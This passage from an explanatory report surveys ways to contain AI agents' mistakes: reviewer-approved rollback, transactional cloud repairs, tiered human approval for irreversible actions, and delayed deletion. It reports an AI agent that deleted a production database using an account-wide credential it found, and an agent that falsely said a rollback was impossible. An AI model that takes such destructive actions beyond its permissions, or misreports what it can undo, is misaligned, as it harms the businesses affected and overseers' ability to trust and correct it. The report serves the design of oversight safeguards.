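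In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to reduce dependence on the agent's own judgement. Their agent can ask for a rollback, but a separate reviewing model decides whether to carry it out. The reviewer also inspects the run at intervals, in case the agent has missed a problem, and checks again sooner if progress looks doubtful. If it approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint where the problem is absent, to preserve as much finished work as possible.

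The system keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt but tries to exclude claims about the current state. For example, "the supplier's invoices are in the second folder" is still useful after a rollback, but "the address is now correct" is no longer true. The method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points compared with the alternatives on three benchmarks.

### Undoing failed repairs in cloud services

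AgentRewind restores only the files in a workspace. In 2025, Yinfang Chen and colleagues described STRATUS, which applies a similar idea to cloud services. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and attempt a repair. A repair can make an outage worse, for instance by restarting a component that others depend on, so STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction. If the service is worse afterwards, the system undoes the repair and the agents try something else.

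On two sets of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. That comparison does not isolate the effect of undoing repairs, since the systems also differed in other ways. The rule also depends on a good measure of the service's condition and an accurate way to reverse each command. Even then, undoing a bad repair restores the service's settings but does not recover orders that customers could not place while it was down.

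Such systems are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that correct an agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse an effect in the outside world. The survey found the last kind to be the rarest. It does not claim to be exhaustive, and its focus on stored information may have left out some tools for undoing file changes. One practical obstacle, according to the survey, is that a system can undo an action only if it recorded at the time what the action affected, and most agents do not keep such a record.

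### Saving first and gating the irreversible step

A mixed design lets the agent act freely when the system can undo the effects and requires permission when it cannot. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions into five tiers, each with a default control.

| Tier | Example | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading files | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Local and reversible | Editing a separate copy of a project | Automatic, with a record of changes |
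| Shared and reversible | Proposing a draft change to colleagues | Notify people |
| External and consequential | Sending an email or publishing grades | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data | Two people approve, or someone uses a closely logged emergency override |

For the supplier task, the design might work as follows.

1. The system saves the spreadsheet.
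2. The agent edits the address, checks its work and rewinds as often as it needs to.
3. It prepares the payment and the email as drafts without sending either.
4. A person reviews the edited spreadsheet, the draft email, and the exact amount and recipient of the payment.
5. The system checks that nothing relevant has changed since the approval, then makes the payment with a saved idempotence key. If the request times out, it finds out whether the payment went through before trying again.
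6. Once the payment has succeeded, the system sends the email.

The person in the fourth step reviews finished work, which is the advantage GoEX claimed for acting first, but the money has not yet left the account. The order also matters, because if the email went out first and the payment then failed, the company would have to send a correction.

This design also produces fewer prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times. People might read eight prompts more carefully than a thousand, but Yan's participants did not become more careful when they saw fewer.

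### Identifying the irreversible step

The mixed design depends on sorting actions correctly. The simplest method is for a designer to label each tool in advance, but the same action can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting service. In spring 2026, an AI agent deleted that database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab shows that the deletion took a single web request.

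If a person deleted a database through Railway's website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The agent used Railway's API, where the same deletion took effect immediately, with no undo option. A designer who had seen only the website would have labelled the action reversible. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. It explains that the agent had found a long-lived, account-wide credential on a developer's computer.

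The delay makes a mistake repairable only if somebody notices it in time. The expected loss that recovery cannot repair is

*U* = (loss from a permanent deletion) × (chance that nobody notices before the deadline).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that permanently losing a database would cost $50,000 and that users notice 90% of wrongful deletions within 48 hours. The delay then reduces *U* from $50,000 to $5,000. If the provider kept the data for 28 days and users noticed 99% of them in that time, *U* would fall to $500. A gate may still be worthwhile in both cases, especially for data that people rarely look at.

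An agent's answer about whether it can undo an action is unreliable. Replit's agent reported that a rollback was impossible when it was not, and wrongly reporting that one was possible would be more dangerous. Access to the documentation should help, but a service may not behave as documented. A test like Grigorev's nightly restoration gives better evidence, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or, like his original ones, may disappear along with the database.

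AgentRewind can restore files inside the workspace, but it cannot undo the effects of network requests or calls to outside services. A system can therefore allow changes to files it has saved and treat any action that reaches outside the workspace as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. This is fail-safe because the system checks unfamiliar actions before running them. It will also block some harmless actions, since many network requests only look something up. Designers can reduce these false blocks by listing requests they know to be harmless, and a classifier can help with commands whose effects are unclear.

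Even a change inside the workspace can become irreversible when other people act on it. Suppose an agent puts the wrong prices in an online shop's price list, and 30 customers place orders before anyone notices. The system can restore the old list in a second, but the shop still has to decide whether to honour the orders.
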